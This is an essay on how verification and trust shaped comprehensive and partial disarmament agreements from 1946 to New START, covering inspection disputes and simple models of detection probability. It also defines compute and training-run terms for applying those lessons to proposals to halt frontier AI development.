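# Verification and trust in comprehensive and partial disarmament agreements, and in proposals to halt frontier AI

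## What do verification, trust, and comprehensive and partial disarmament mean?

In a disarmament agreement, states commit to limit, reduce or give up weapons and military activities. Since 1945 governments have often named complete disarmament as their goal. *The politics of verification*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), recounts that in June 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a way to eliminate nuclear weapons, and that in 1961 they signed a joint statement of principles for general and complete disarmament. This means abolishing all armed forces and weapons beyond those that states need for internal order and UN peacekeeping. The two governments' later agreements were partial. The 1963 test ban left underground explosions legal, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s led to caps on missile launchers, and a 1987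 treaty removed one class of missile from their arsenals.

The usual explanation is that neither side could verify the larger promise or trust the other to keep it. It now also comes up in arguments over whether states could agree to halt the most advanced AI development. Testing it requires fairly exact definitions, because diplomats and scholars have each used "disarmament", "verification" and "trust" in several senses.

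### Comprehensive and partial agreements

"Disarmament" is the loosest of these terms. Burns, in *Arms Control and Disarmament*, says it became popular in the nineteenth century, especially with the Hague Conference of 1899, when people used it for any effort to limit, reduce or control weapons. The United Nations still uses it that way, for everything from small steps that lower tension to general and complete disarmament. In the early 1950s academic specialists in nuclear strategy switched to "arms control", partly because "disarmament" sounded utopian. Most of them wanted to make nuclear deterrence more stable and only occasionally wanted fewer weapons. Kifleyesus-Matschie (2006), in *The role of Verification in International Relations*, adds that disarmament is both a process, in which states get rid of weapons, and an end state, in which no state ever rearms.

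Agreements are easier to sort by what they cover and whom they bind. On coverage, a comprehensive agreement ends a whole activity or class of weapons, or all major weapons, for every party. A partial agreement limits, reports on or bans only some weapons, places, sizes or activities. The Rush-Bagot Agreement of 1817 was very partial. It allowed Britain and the United States one armed vessel each on Lake Ontario, of no more than a hundred tons and with a single eighteen-pound cannon, plus a few more like it on the other lakes. Both sides went on building fortifications. Even so, Burns ranks it among the most successful American arms control efforts.

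An agreement's membership is separate from the range of weapons it covers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles but bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. In the same period, the United States was seeking a chemical weapons ban that would bind every nation with the capability. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, described both in a December 1987 speech, which is reproduced in the CIA's declassified file *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). An agreement with many members can also bind them unequally. For example, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only the states without nuclear weapons to accept international safeguards.

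Whether a disarmament agreement is comprehensive or partial depends on the class of weapons considered. The INF Treaty was comprehensive for intermediate-range missiles but partial for nuclear weapons as a whole. Nitze told his audience that roughly 4,000 nuclear warheads would remain in Europe on other delivery systems after the missiles were gone.

A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting capability, such as a hotline or a notification. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, gives the example of the 1986 Stockholm agreement, under which European states shared data on their military exercises and invited observers from the opposing alliance to some of them.

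### How verification works

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties keep an agreement. Woolf, an analyst at the US Congressional Research Service, divides it into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. States first declare what they have. Others then monitor them from a distance, inspectors visit, and governments judge the evidence and respond.

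A declaration lists the numbers, locations and characteristics of the weapons that the treaty covers, which gives the other parties a baseline to check. This works only if the treaty defines what to count. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 allowed the United States and Russia no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each on 31 December 2012, but the two governments never agreed on a definition of such a warhead. Woolf explains that each side declared whatever number it wanted to count, and that neither could confirm the other's figure. The limit also applied only on that day, the treaty's last, so neither side could violate it earlier.

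States monitor each other mostly through national technical means, which are their own satellites, seismometers and other remote sensors, operated from outside the other side's territory. They would use these for intelligence even without a treaty, but a treaty can make monitoring easier. In the 1972 SALT agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's sensors. In SALT II, signed in 1979, they agreed that similar weapons subject to different limits would have visible differences, so that satellite photographs could show, for example, which bombers could carry nuclear cruise missiles. Analysts compare sources and try to resolve contradictions, but some ambiguity usually remains.

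In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors examine a place in person. The INF Treaty was the first to allow extensive on-site inspection on American and Soviet soil, including continuous monitoring outside one missile assembly plant in each country. Under the START Treaty of 1991, inspectors could also arrive at short notice and check how many warheads a deployed missile carried. But an inspection shows only one place at one time, on terms that the inspected state has to accept beforehand (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009).

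Inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets and so weaken the inspected state, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. William Colby, a former CIA director, once doubted that Lockheed would like having Soviet colonels walk through its secret aircraft workshops. Similarly, Nitze explained that the United States did not seek "anytime, anywhere" inspection in the INF Treaty because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same right on American soil.

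Declarations, monitoring and inspections produce evidence, but deciding what it means is, in Woolf's words, "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". Treaty texts and the data have gaps, so political leaders must decide whether an ambiguous activity matters. Ifft, writing on the lessons of past treaties for deep nuclear cuts, also separates whether anyone can detect illegal activity from who decides that it is illegal. The United States makes the same distinction before ratification. According to The Foreign Service Journal, the Secretary of State signs an assessment of whether a treaty is verifiable, and the intelligence agencies write their own assessment of what they can monitor.

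The division is less clean than this suggests. A February 1988 newspaper clipping in the same CIA file describes a dispute over how many SS-20 missiles the Soviet Union had, after Moscow declared 650. Citing unnamed sources, the reporter claimed that senior Pentagon officials had asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate. If the story is right, there was political pressure on the evidence before anyone formally judged it.

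A government that concludes another party has violated a treaty can raise the matter quietly, take it to a commission the treaty set up for that purpose, change its own forces to cancel the advantage, or leave the treaty. Kifleyesus-Matschie treats sanctions as closely related to verification but outside it. That distinction has some merit, since a government that is good at detecting violations may still respond to them badly. Many American critics in the 1970s and 1980s opposed treaties with the Soviet Union, however good the monitoring was, because they thought the United States would detect Soviet cheating and then do nothing.

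### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

Every treaty leaves some chance that a violation will go undetected even after all the agreed checks, which is called the residual uncertainty. This is partly because, as SIPRI puts it, evidence can prove that a state has broken an agreement, but no amount of it can prove total compliance. Governments therefore need a standard for how much uncertainty they will accept.

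President Nixon gave his SALT negotiators a test for verification, which was whether the United States could spot evasion large enough to pose a significant risk in time to mount a sufficient response. Officials under Nixon, Ford and Carter called a treaty that passed this test "adequately verifiable". Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told the Senate that the Soviet Union faced a "double bind" because cheating small enough to hide would not matter militarily, and the United States would detect anything larger in time to act.

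The Reagan administration thought this standard too lax. It believed that the Soviet Union would break provisions even where it gained no military advantage, and that the United States would suffer politically if Moscow seemed to violate treaties at will. The administration's new standard, "effective verification", required the ability to detect those violations too. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a conservative account from the period, describes the new standard as stricter and links it to on-site inspection.

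In practice, the "adequate" and "effective" standards differed little. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes Nitze's definition of effective verification as the ability to detect any "militarily significant" move beyond the limits in time to deny the other side the benefit, which is close to Nixon's test. Woolf also finds the two standards quite similar once officials had a treaty to defend before the Senate. Gottemoeller (2010), testifying for the Obama administration on the New START Treaty, again spoke of timely detection of significant cheating. The terms alone do little to distinguish the standards. In 1977 senators preferred "adequate" to "effective" because they found it less ambiguous, and in 1988 the UN General Assembly endorsed principles that call for verification both "adequate and effective".

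The main disagreement was about small violations, and SIPRI links it to military doctrine. People who thought a marginal lead in nuclear weapons was worthless could overlook minor cheating, while those who thought such a lead gave a country political leverage could not.

Woolf considers a violation militarily significant if it might undermine the security of the other parties. Nitze's defence of the INF Treaty illustrates this reasoning. He conceded that the Soviet Union could hide a missile somewhere on its territory. But it could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain the bases they needed without the United States noticing, and without tests, training and bases it would have no usable force. According to the press report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, he told the Senate that a hidden force would also become steadily less reliable.

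The response window is the time between detecting a violation and the point at which a response would come too late. Breakout is a secret or sudden violation intended to gain a decisive lead before others can respond. SIPRI treats the risk from any violation as proportional to both the probability that it succeeds and the size of the consequences if it does, so a breakout can be a serious risk even when it is unlikely. SIPRI sees no objective way to decide how high the probability of detection should be. A government that wants assurance might demand a 90 per cent chance of detecting a secret nuclear test, while a 30 per cent chance might be enough to deter a potential cheat.

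How large a violation seems also depends on what it is compared with. One proposal to end the production of nuclear explosive material was considered adequately verifiable if monitors had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production that exceeded a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. Monitors could therefore miss about one per cent of the stockpile a year, or 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. That is small relative to the stockpile, but by SIPRI's reckoning it is enough for at least 1,000 weapons. A violation that military planners could tolerate can still be politically ruinous. Brown remarked that a president who called this standard adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

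### What people mean by trust

In the 1980s, American politicians often opened discussions of arms control by saying that they did not trust the Russians. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president, said so in a televised debate in 1984. Trust in this sense is the belief that the other side means well and will keep its promises because it made them. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, meant this kind of trust when he wrote to President Truman in 1945 that the only way to make a man trustworthy is to trust him.

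A government can also trust an adversary because it thinks compliance is in the adversary's interest. Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, defended the Moscow Treaty's lack of detailed verification on these grounds, telling senators that neither side had an interest in evading its terms. Such trust does not require goodwill. Kifleyesus-Matschie notes that Egypt and Israel had none when they signed the Sinai agreements, yet the demilitarised zone made both more secure.

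The remaining sense is confidence in the evidence. Nitze claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the United States would get some sign of a meaningful Soviet violation of the INF Treaty. His confidence was in inspectors, satellites and treaty text, and someone who thought the worst of Soviet intentions could have shared it.

People easily confuse these senses, sometimes with bad results. Kifleyesus-Matschie retells a story from Xenophon about a Greek army withdrawing from Persia about 2,400 years ago. The Greek commander told his Persian counterpart that he could find no evidence of hostile intent, which he mistook for evidence of goodwill, and proposed a meeting to end the suspicion between them. The Persians killed the Greek commanders at a banquet. The strategist Thomas Schelling drew the moral that one should want "to be as confident as the true state of affairs justifies".

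Kifleyesus-Matschie quotes a dictionary definition of verification as "the inverse of trust". This is right if trust means belief in the other state's goodwill, since a state that is sure of the other's good intentions has little reason to check, but wrong if trust means confidence in the evidence, because verification is supposed to produce that confidence.

### The AI terms

A frontier model is an AI model that is at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Developers produce one through a training run, a computation that often takes weeks or months and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a very large body of data. Compute means the chips and processing used to train and run models. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which draws lessons for AI from nuclear treaties, focuses on AI development that needs thousands of highly specialised chips.

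The total work is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Half as many chips would reach the same total in twice the time, so the total measures the size of a training run but not its speed.

In a halt, all parties agree to stop AI development beyond a set line, either temporarily or indefinitely. The line could be an amount of compute or a level of capability. Pacing means slowing the advance of capability so that safety work can keep up, while development continues. A halt is comprehensive for development past its line, and pacing is partial. Partial agreements are not always easier to check. Nitze expected START to need more extensive monitoring of factories than the INF Treaty, because START would limit the number of missiles, whereas the INF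 Treaty banned the missiles it covered.

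## Why did the early plans for complete disarmament fail over inspection?

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to control atomic energy. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, needed a proposal to take to the commission. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, gave the technical work to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The board finished in March.

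### Control first or ban first

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejected a simple agreement to outlaw the use of atomic weapons as unrealistic. It also rejected adding international inspectors to such an agreement. Uranium mines and processing plants can supply power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what each government meant to do with its material. In the report's view, this would take a very large number of inspectors and cause friction with governments. The job would also consist of police and audit work, which would not attract the scientists capable of doing it. The deeper problem was that nations would compete as long as they ran their own plants, and inspection alone could not police that competition.

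The consultants proposed taking the dangerous activities out of national hands. Under *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, keep surveying for new ones, and run the dangerous stages of production itself. Its inspectors would have an easier job because nobody else could lawfully run a uranium mine, so finding one would prove a violation, whatever its owner intended. The consultants were already thinking about the response window, since they wanted danger signals early enough for other nations to act. Acheson's committee forwarded the plan under its official title, *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). The committee preferred an agency that would develop atomic energy as well as inspect it to one with "merely police-like powers".

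*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that its plan would probably hasten the end of the American monopoly, which would end anyway. Within some years, the United States would lose nearly every advantage it had. The report also set the condition that, if the plan collapsed, the United States should still be relatively secure compared with any other nation. This was reasonable for an American board to want, but the Soviet government would see a plan that kept the United States ahead until the last step quite differently.

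Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his delegate, presented the American proposal on 14 June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international authority but added punishments and a firm order of events. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from Australia's foreign minister to his government, quoted that order. The control system had to be working, with penalties in place, before the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch also wanted to stop the great powers from using their veto to escape punishment. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates received the speech warmly but told each other privately that the veto clause was "unrealistic".

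Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse. Smith (1946) reported in a telegram from the US embassy in Moscow that Gromyko's terms were a ban on producing and using atomic weapons and the destruction of existing stocks. According to *Lessons Learned from 70 years of nuclear weapons* (Sliwon, 2015), some framework for inspection could follow. In June 1947 the Soviet Union did propose international control over the production of atomic materials, but not over research.

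Under the sequence Baruch proposed, the Soviet Union would have handed over its uranium, stopped its own bomb programme and admitted foreign inspectors while the United States still had bombs. It would also have had to wait for Washington to agree that the control system was adequate. *Verification* (Kokeyev and Androsov, 1990), a study by two Soviet foreign ministry officials, explains that Moscow saw this as an attempt to preserve American superiority. It also acknowledges that Soviet diplomats wanted proposals that would let their country catch up in atomic research if the Americans refused a ban.

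Gromyko's sequence of steps would have required the United States to destroy the only atomic bombs in the world before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Soviet Union, which did not test a bomb until 1949, had none to destroy. Whichever side went first would have had to trust the other to follow.

### The Soviet concession of 1955

For years Moscow demanded an unconditional ban on nuclear weapons. It dropped this demand in September 1954, briefly revived it in February 1955, and then made a far more detailed offer on 10 May 1955 in a private UN subcommittee of five countries. The Soviet delegation accepted the Western figures for armed forces, which were 1 to 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. It also accepted the Western timing for nuclear disarmament and a single control body.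 Jules Moch, the French delegate, said the offer looked "too good to be true". The fullest account is *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a study that the US arms control agency funded.

The same document conceded that there were "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for making atomic and hydrogen weapons in secret, and argued that a treaty claiming to prevent this would create a false sense of security. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, told his allies the next day, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control."

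The problem was partly technical. Inspectors who arrive at a reactor can watch what it produces from then on, but they depend heavily on the owner's records to know whether any of its past output is missing. By 1955 the American and Soviet governments had each been making nuclear explosive material for years, and either could have put some aside. The accumulated material also undermined the 1946 scheme, which relied on controlling uranium from the mine onwards and so worked best before anyone had large stocks.

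Clemens and Griffiths see a contradiction in the May proposals, which called for complete nuclear disarmament while admitting that nobody could be sure it had been carried out. Moscow tried to resolve this by starting with measures that would reduce fear. Inspectors at fixed posts in large ports, at railway junctions and airfields, and on main roads would watch for preparations for a surprise attack, and nuclear tests would be banned early on. Once relations had improved, states might accept unrestricted inspection or, as Moscow seems to have thought more likely, no longer feel the need for it.

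The two sides also still disagreed about where inspectors could go, and much of the later argument was about this. The Western text gave inspectors unrestricted access to installations "as required by them", which let them decide what they needed to see. The Soviet text gave them unrestricted access "within the limits of the supervisory functions they exercise", and only to places on an agreed list.

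Western governments welcomed the Soviet offer but did little to pursue it. Over Soviet objections, they adjourned the subcommittee until after the Geneva summit that July. At the summit, President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the two countries would photograph each other's territory from the air. Moscow refused. Kokeyev and Androsov attribute the refusal to fear that the photographs would help the United States, which had many times more nuclear weapons, aim a disarming first strike.

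On 6 September Harold Stassen, the American delegate, announced a "reservation" on every disarmament position the United States had taken before the summit. He called for more research into the control problems that the Soviet statement had raised. The United States therefore no longer stood by the proposals that the Soviet Union had just moved towards. The American government had begun reviewing its policy that March and did not finish until November 1956.

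Both governments now became more interested in partial measures, which a hidden stockpile was less likely to ruin. The Soviet plan of March 1956 proposed to reduce only conventional forces, so the question of secret nuclear production did not come up. Moscow also listed three steps that states could take without waiting for a general agreement: an end to thermonuclear tests, a ban on atomic weapons among troops in Germany, and a cut of up to 15 per cent in military budgets. Gromyko said that linking conventional and atomic disarmament had been "a serious obstacle on the way to agreement".

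The Soviet plan of March 1956 would also have given inspectors access to military units, arms depots, bases and weapons factories. Clemens and Griffiths read this as an offer to allow inspection of all conventional armaments, including those a state kept, and say that most commentators at the time overlooked how far it went. If they are right, Moscow briefly offered for conventional arms roughly what it would refuse in 1961. Nobody found out how serious the offer was, because for the rest of that year the two sides mostly failed to address each other's proposals. Moscow's April 1957 proposal for a first-stage agreement left out this access.

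Partial measures did not bring quick agreement either. In 1957 the Western governments wanted a list of limited steps, and the Soviet government, after opening with another comprehensive plan, agreed to discuss them. But the West wanted all the steps accepted before any could start, so, as with a comprehensive plan, disagreement over any one step could block them all. Valerian Zorin, the Soviet delegate, attacked the talks for 90 minutes on 27 August, and his government then refused to take further part in the subcommittee.

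### The clause on retained forces

Nikita Khrushchev revived the idea of complete disarmament at the United Nations in September 1959, proposing to abolish all armed forces in four years. Inspectors would have free access to everything once disarmament was complete. Kokeyev and Androsov present this as an answer to a real dilemma. Inspectors need to enter military sites, but what they learn could help an attacker as long as any country is still armed. Once no country has an army, the information is harmless. But Western governments would have had to disarm for four years before they could inspect freely.

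The ten countries that discussed the plan in Geneva in 1960 could not agree on where to begin. The Communist delegations accused the West of wanting control before disarmament, and the Western delegations accused the Soviet Union of wanting the reverse. The Soviet Union would not let anyone verify the starting figures for the reductions. On 27 June the Polish chairman called only on Communist speakers, declared the conference over and left with his allies.

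John McCloy, for the United States, and Zorin then negotiated privately from June 1961. On 20 September they published eight principles for future talks, the *McCloy-Zorin Accords* (1961). Disarmament would proceed in stages, each beginning only after a decision that the previous stage had been carried out and verified. No state was to gain a military advantage at any point. Inspectors could go anywhere that effective verification required, and no state could veto a visit. The last principle encouraged smaller agreements in the meantime, provided they would form part of the whole programme.

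The Soviet concession on inspection was narrower than it looks, because it did not cover the forces and weapons each side kept. The Americans had wanted a further clause under which inspectors would confirm both that reductions took place and that "retained armed forces and armaments do not exceed agreed levels at any stage". Zorin refused. His government accepted control over disarmament but objected to what it called "inspection over armaments". The statement went out without the clause, and Zorin and McCloy exchanged letters about it.

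An example shows why the clause mattered. Suppose a state declares 300 missiles and agrees to destroy 100. Inspectors count all 100 as they are destroyed, which leaves a declared total of 200. If the state actually had 500, it still has 400, twice as many as its rival believes. The inspectors would have seen the same thing in both cases. The state could cheat just by declaring too few missiles at the start, without building any in secret during the treaty.

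To rule this out, someone has to check the 200. But an inspector who confirms that number will probably also learn where the missiles and their launch sites are. Kokeyev and Androsov say that the military balance in the 1950s and 1960s did not favour the Soviet Union, which therefore did not want inspectors gathering intelligence on its weapons while no disarmament was taking place. A country with the smaller force has more reason to rely on secrecy, because its opponent might be able to destroy the entire force in one attack. The clause that protected the United States from a false declaration would therefore also have helped it to strike Soviet weapons more accurately.

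### The two drafts of 1962

A committee of eighteen nations met in Geneva in March 1962, without France, to turn the principles into a treaty. Zorin and Dean (1962), in *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference*, sent the United Nations the Soviet draft along with their progress report. The American outline is in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962). Both governments proposed three stages, supervised by an International Disarmament Organization. Under both plans, states would eventually keep only what they needed for internal order and UN peacekeeping, but the plans differed on how states should reach that point.

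| | Soviet draft, 15 March | US outline, 18 April |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | Four years | Three years, three more, then an agreed period |
| First stage | 15 months | Three years |
| Missiles and bombers in the first stage | Destruction of all that could carry nuclear weapons | 30 per cent cut in each category |
| Foreign bases | All closed in the first stage | Reductions from the second stage |
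| US and Soviet forces after the first stage | 1.7 million each, including civilian employees | 2.1 million each, in uniform |
| Nuclear warheads | Destruction in the second stage | Gone by the end of the third stage |
| Inspection | Each reduction as it happens, and access everywhere at the end | Reductions, and retained forces through zones that open gradually |

The first stage caused most of the trouble. The Soviet Union would have lost its missiles, but the United States would have lost its missiles, bombers and the overseas bases its alliances relied on, all within 15 months. Clemens and Griffiths call a similar provision in the Soviet plan of 1960 absolutely unacceptable to Washington and London, because it would have ended their main means of deterrence. The American percentage cuts were also biased, because they preserved the stronger side's lead. If one side has 1,000 missiles and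 the other 200, a 30 per cent cut leaves 700 and 140, so the first side still has five times as many.

The Soviet draft followed Zorin's position on inspection closely. Each disarmament measure would come with the controls needed to verify it. Inspectors would go to the places where troops disbanded and states destroyed their weapons. Some other provisions were quite intrusive. Financial inspectors could read the records of central budget offices, and teams would examine every peaceful rocket before its launch. In the second stage, inspectors could enter any enterprise that mined nuclear raw materials or used atomic energy. Because the draft abolished all nuclear missiles so early, inspectors would have no permitted number of missiles to check. That narrowed the dispute over retained forces, but it did not address undeclared missiles, since inspectors could go anywhere they liked only after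 disarmament was complete.

The Americans tried to solve the same problem with inspection by zones. Each state would divide its territory into an agreed number of zones and declare the total weapons and forces in each, without saying exactly where they were. It would reveal the locations in a zone only after the other side had chosen that zone for inspection. Inspectors would then search the zone from the air and on the ground while others watched for weapons moving in or out. The zone would stay open to inspection afterwards, and more zones would be opened as disarmament went on, until inspectors had covered the whole country by the end of the third stage.

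This works like an audit by random sample. Suppose a country has ten zones, and inspectors choose three during the first stage and find everything in the zones they open. If the country has hidden missiles in one zone, the chance of catching it is 30 per cent. If it has spread them over three zones, the chance that inspectors open at least one is 1 − (7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8), or about 71 per cent. So a large violation is much harder to hide than a small one, and the country still keeps the locations in its other seven zones secret.

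Moscow rejected this ingenious compromise as "inspection prior to disarmament", which it equated with espionage. The objection had some substance, because by the end of the first stage in this example, nearly a third of Soviet territory would have been open to inspectors while the United States still had 70 per cent of its missiles and bombers. Washington left the number of zones open to negotiation, so the two governments could have negotiated the pace, but they never did. In *Question of General and Complete Disarmament*, Stevenson (1962) forwarded two American amendments from August of that year, but these concerned the transition between stages and limits on weapons production.

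Moscow also made concessions. In July it accepted cuts of about 30 per cent in conventional arms, but wanted them to cover all such arms, including light weapons that would be very hard to count. It also offered to split the difference on troop numbers at 1.9 million. In September Gromyko said that the two powers could each keep a small, agreed number of missiles on their own territory until the end of the second stage, as a "nuclear umbrella" against cheating. This made the plan less dangerous for the United States, but it revived the question that Zorin had refused to settle, because someone would have to check that neither power kept more missiles than agreed. When Western diplomats asked for details, the Soviet delegate insisted that they first accept the idea in principle.

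### Was verification a pretext?

Perhaps neither government meant to disarm, and each asked for inspection terms that it knew the other would refuse. Kokeyev and Androsov cite an American writer, William Frye, who reported that sceptics had raised this suspicion about the Western demand for inspection before any agreement on the size of reductions. Kokeyev and Androsov themselves say that both sides tried to outwit each other in a propaganda game, and that the West often used verification as an excuse to delay talks when it did not want progress. But they accept that in some cases Western governments sincerely wanted agreements they could verify. This concession is more credible because, as Soviet officials, they had little reason to flatter the West.

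The American reservation of September 1955 is probably the best evidence for the pretext theory. A government that wanted agreement on its own terms might have pressed ahead when its opponent accepted many of them. But Moscow had made concessions on force levels and timing while leaving the main differences over inspection unresolved, so the episode is not conclusive. There is similar evidence on the Soviet side. Clemens and Griffiths suspect that Moscow meant to drop its comprehensive package of March 1957 once it had brought some propaganda gain. They also doubt that any of the Soviet plans of 1957 to 1962 could have been a basis for agreement, because each contained measures that would have crippled Western security. The US government funded their study, which might be a reason to discount these judgments a little, but the terms of the 1962 draft support them.

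Other evidence fits the theory badly. In early 1955 the World Peace Council, which campaigned in support of Soviet policy, was collecting signatures against nuclear war. Moscow did not help this campaign by announcing a few months later that a ban on nuclear weapons might miss hidden ones. The Soviet press also barely mentioned the American reservation, and the official journal of the Communist parties did not report it until late November. Clemens and Griffiths think Moscow held back because it wanted better relations with moderate Western leaders. That was also a political calculation, but a government interested only in embarrassing its opponent would not have made it. On the American side, Lilienthal's consultants had proposed giving up a monopoly, which seems too large a concession to make just for a pretext.

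Public proposals are poor evidence of private motives, and archives help only a little. The introduction to the Soviet documents in *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes Stalin and Molotov as paying careful attention to the talks without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet proposals of 1946 may therefore have been propaganda, but this does not show that the Soviet objection to the sequence Baruch proposed was insincere, because a government can believe an objection and also find it useful.

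The documents suggest that inspection was a real obstacle, not just a pretext, but that it doesn't fully explain why the plans failed. Nobody knew how to find bombs that a state had already hidden, and checking the weapons a state kept could make them easier to attack. But even perfect inspection would not have saved the 1962 drafts, because the United States would still have refused to give up its missiles, bombers and bases in 15 months, and the Soviet Union would still have disliked percentage cuts that kept it behind.

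Attitudes to inspection also changed with circumstances. Kokeyev and Androsov point out that the positions were reversed in the 1920s. The Soviet Union proposed on-site inspection in 1928, while American instructions for the same disarmament talks ruled out any inspection by foreigners. Kokeyev and Androsov defend Soviet caution in the 1950s and 1960s as understandable for the weaker side, but consider it an anachronism once the two arsenals became roughly equal around 1970. They think the superpowers could have agreed on more effective verification in the 1970s.

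## Why does deeper disarmament need surer verification?

The American outline of 1962 would have given inspectors access to more of each country as its arsenal shrank, on the reasoning that a hidden weapon matters more when fewer legal ones remain.

Suppose two countries keep 1,550 warheads each, which was the limit on deployed strategic warheads in the New START Treaty. If one of them hides another 20, it has about 1.3 per cent more than its rival. The rival can still destroy it many times over, so the extra 20 are of little use for war or blackmail. But if both have agreed to keep none, the same 20 warheads give the cheat a nuclear monopoly, and its rival cannot retaliate in kind.

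Between these extremes, the ratio is a poor guide to the danger. If each side is allowed 100 warheads and one secretly keeps 120, it has a 20 per cent lead, but its rival's 100 would still deter it if most of them could survive a first strike. The danger rises sharply once the hidden weapons could help to destroy the rival's whole force, which depends on how well the rival protects its weapons as well as on how many it has.

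Fetter (1996), a physicist who has advised the US government, thinks the common view that nobody could verify nuclear abolition is too pessimistic. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, he reports three reasons for that view: a few hidden weapons would be valuable, warheads are small enough to hide, and people would still know how to build them. He points to South Africa, which had built about half a dozen bombs and which the international community had recently judged to be completely disarmed. This is encouraging, though a country with so few bombs has much less to account for than the United States or Russia.

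Old counting errors also become more important as arsenals shrink. If foreign analysts underestimate a stockpile of 30,000 warheads by 1 per cent, they miss 300. Those 300 would equal nearly a third of a declared arsenal of 1,000, and after complete disarmament they could be the only nuclear weapons in the world. Fetter therefore wanted the nuclear states to start declaring their warheads, materials and production histories in the 1990s, while they still had large stockpiles.

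### How likely must detection be?

A simple model shows how the value of a hidden weapon affects the demands on inspection. A government gains G if it cheats without detection, loses L if someone detects it, and gets zero if it complies. If the probability of detection is p, the expected payoff from cheating is

(1 − p)G − pL

Cheating does not pay when this is below zero, which happens when

p > G/(G + L)

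Let L be 40. While both sides have large arsenals, a few hidden warheads bring little benefit, so G might be 10. Inspectors then need more than a 20 per cent chance of catching the cheat (10/50). When both arsenals are near zero, G might be 160 for the same warheads, which raises the threshold to 80 per cent (160/200). These numbers are arbitrary, but the threshold rises whenever G grows by a larger proportion than L.

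Governments could also try to increase the loss a cheater faces if caught. If inspectors have at most a 20 per cent chance of detecting cheating, the loss (L) has to be more than four times the gain (G) to deter it. With G at 160, L would have to exceed 640, 16 times the original figure.

The formula omits, among other things, a cheat's choice of how much to hide. A larger violation brings a larger gain but is easier to detect, so G and p tend to rise together. Harold Brown relied on this in his "double bind" argument, which held that any violation small enough to hide would be militarily pointless. The argument is weaker when arsenals are near zero, because 20 warheads may then be both easy to hide and extremely valuable.

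The model also leaves out timing. If inspectors discover a secret force only a day before it is ready, other governments can't do much in response. The model has no false alarms either. If inspectors often accuse honest governments, complying becomes less attractive relative to cheating. And the model's payoff of zero for compliance is wrong if a government suspects its rival of cheating, because complying might then leave it defenceless. Such a government might hide a few warheads as insurance even if it would prefer a world in which nobody had any.

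SIPRI is sceptical of such calculations. Analysts can estimate the chance that a network of seismometers will detect an explosion of a given size, but they cannot quantify the political damage from getting caught or the benefit of a lower risk of war. SIPRI thinks game theory can describe some decisions in outline but is "hopelessly inadequate" for real verification problems. This is a good reason not to use the formula to decide how many inspectors to hire. It weakens the general argument less, because that argument only requires the gain from cheating to grow faster than the loss.

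Deterring a government from cheating is also different from reassuring its rival. *Arms inspection* (Finkelstein, 1962) lists three purposes of inspection: deterring violations, detecting them, and giving the parties confidence that everyone is complying. If the threshold for deterrence is 0.2, a detection probability of 0.3 should be enough to deter. But a government that cheated anyway would go undetected seven times out of ten. Its rival might accept those odds if it had 1,550 warheads. If it had none, it would probably want a much higher chance of detection, even if it thought cheating unlikely.

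Several unreliable checks can be fairly reliable together. If three independent methods each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. To check a ban on producing missiles, Finkelstein suggests visiting factories, following the work of people who know how to build missiles, checking stocks of critical parts and watching for test flights. A wide agreement has an advantage because it brings more kinds of inspection into the same country, and they can reinforce each other.

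But cheats adapt to inspection rules. Finkelstein quotes Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's warning that, under a fixed quota of inspections, a government could create suspicious evidence, wait for the inspectors to use up their quota on it, and then cheat safely until the next period began.

### Wiesner's curve

In 1961 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, drew a graph of how inspection should change as disarmament proceeds. The graph, which SIPRI reproduces, has no units. As the number of legal weapons falls over time, each side can accept less uncertainty, and inspection increases. The first cuts need little checking because both sides still have powerful forces. Wiesner's curve ends with a small, permanent nuclear force on each side. SIPRI reasons that if the curve continued to zero weapons, the acceptable uncertainty would also be close to zero and the amount of inspection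 would be intolerable.

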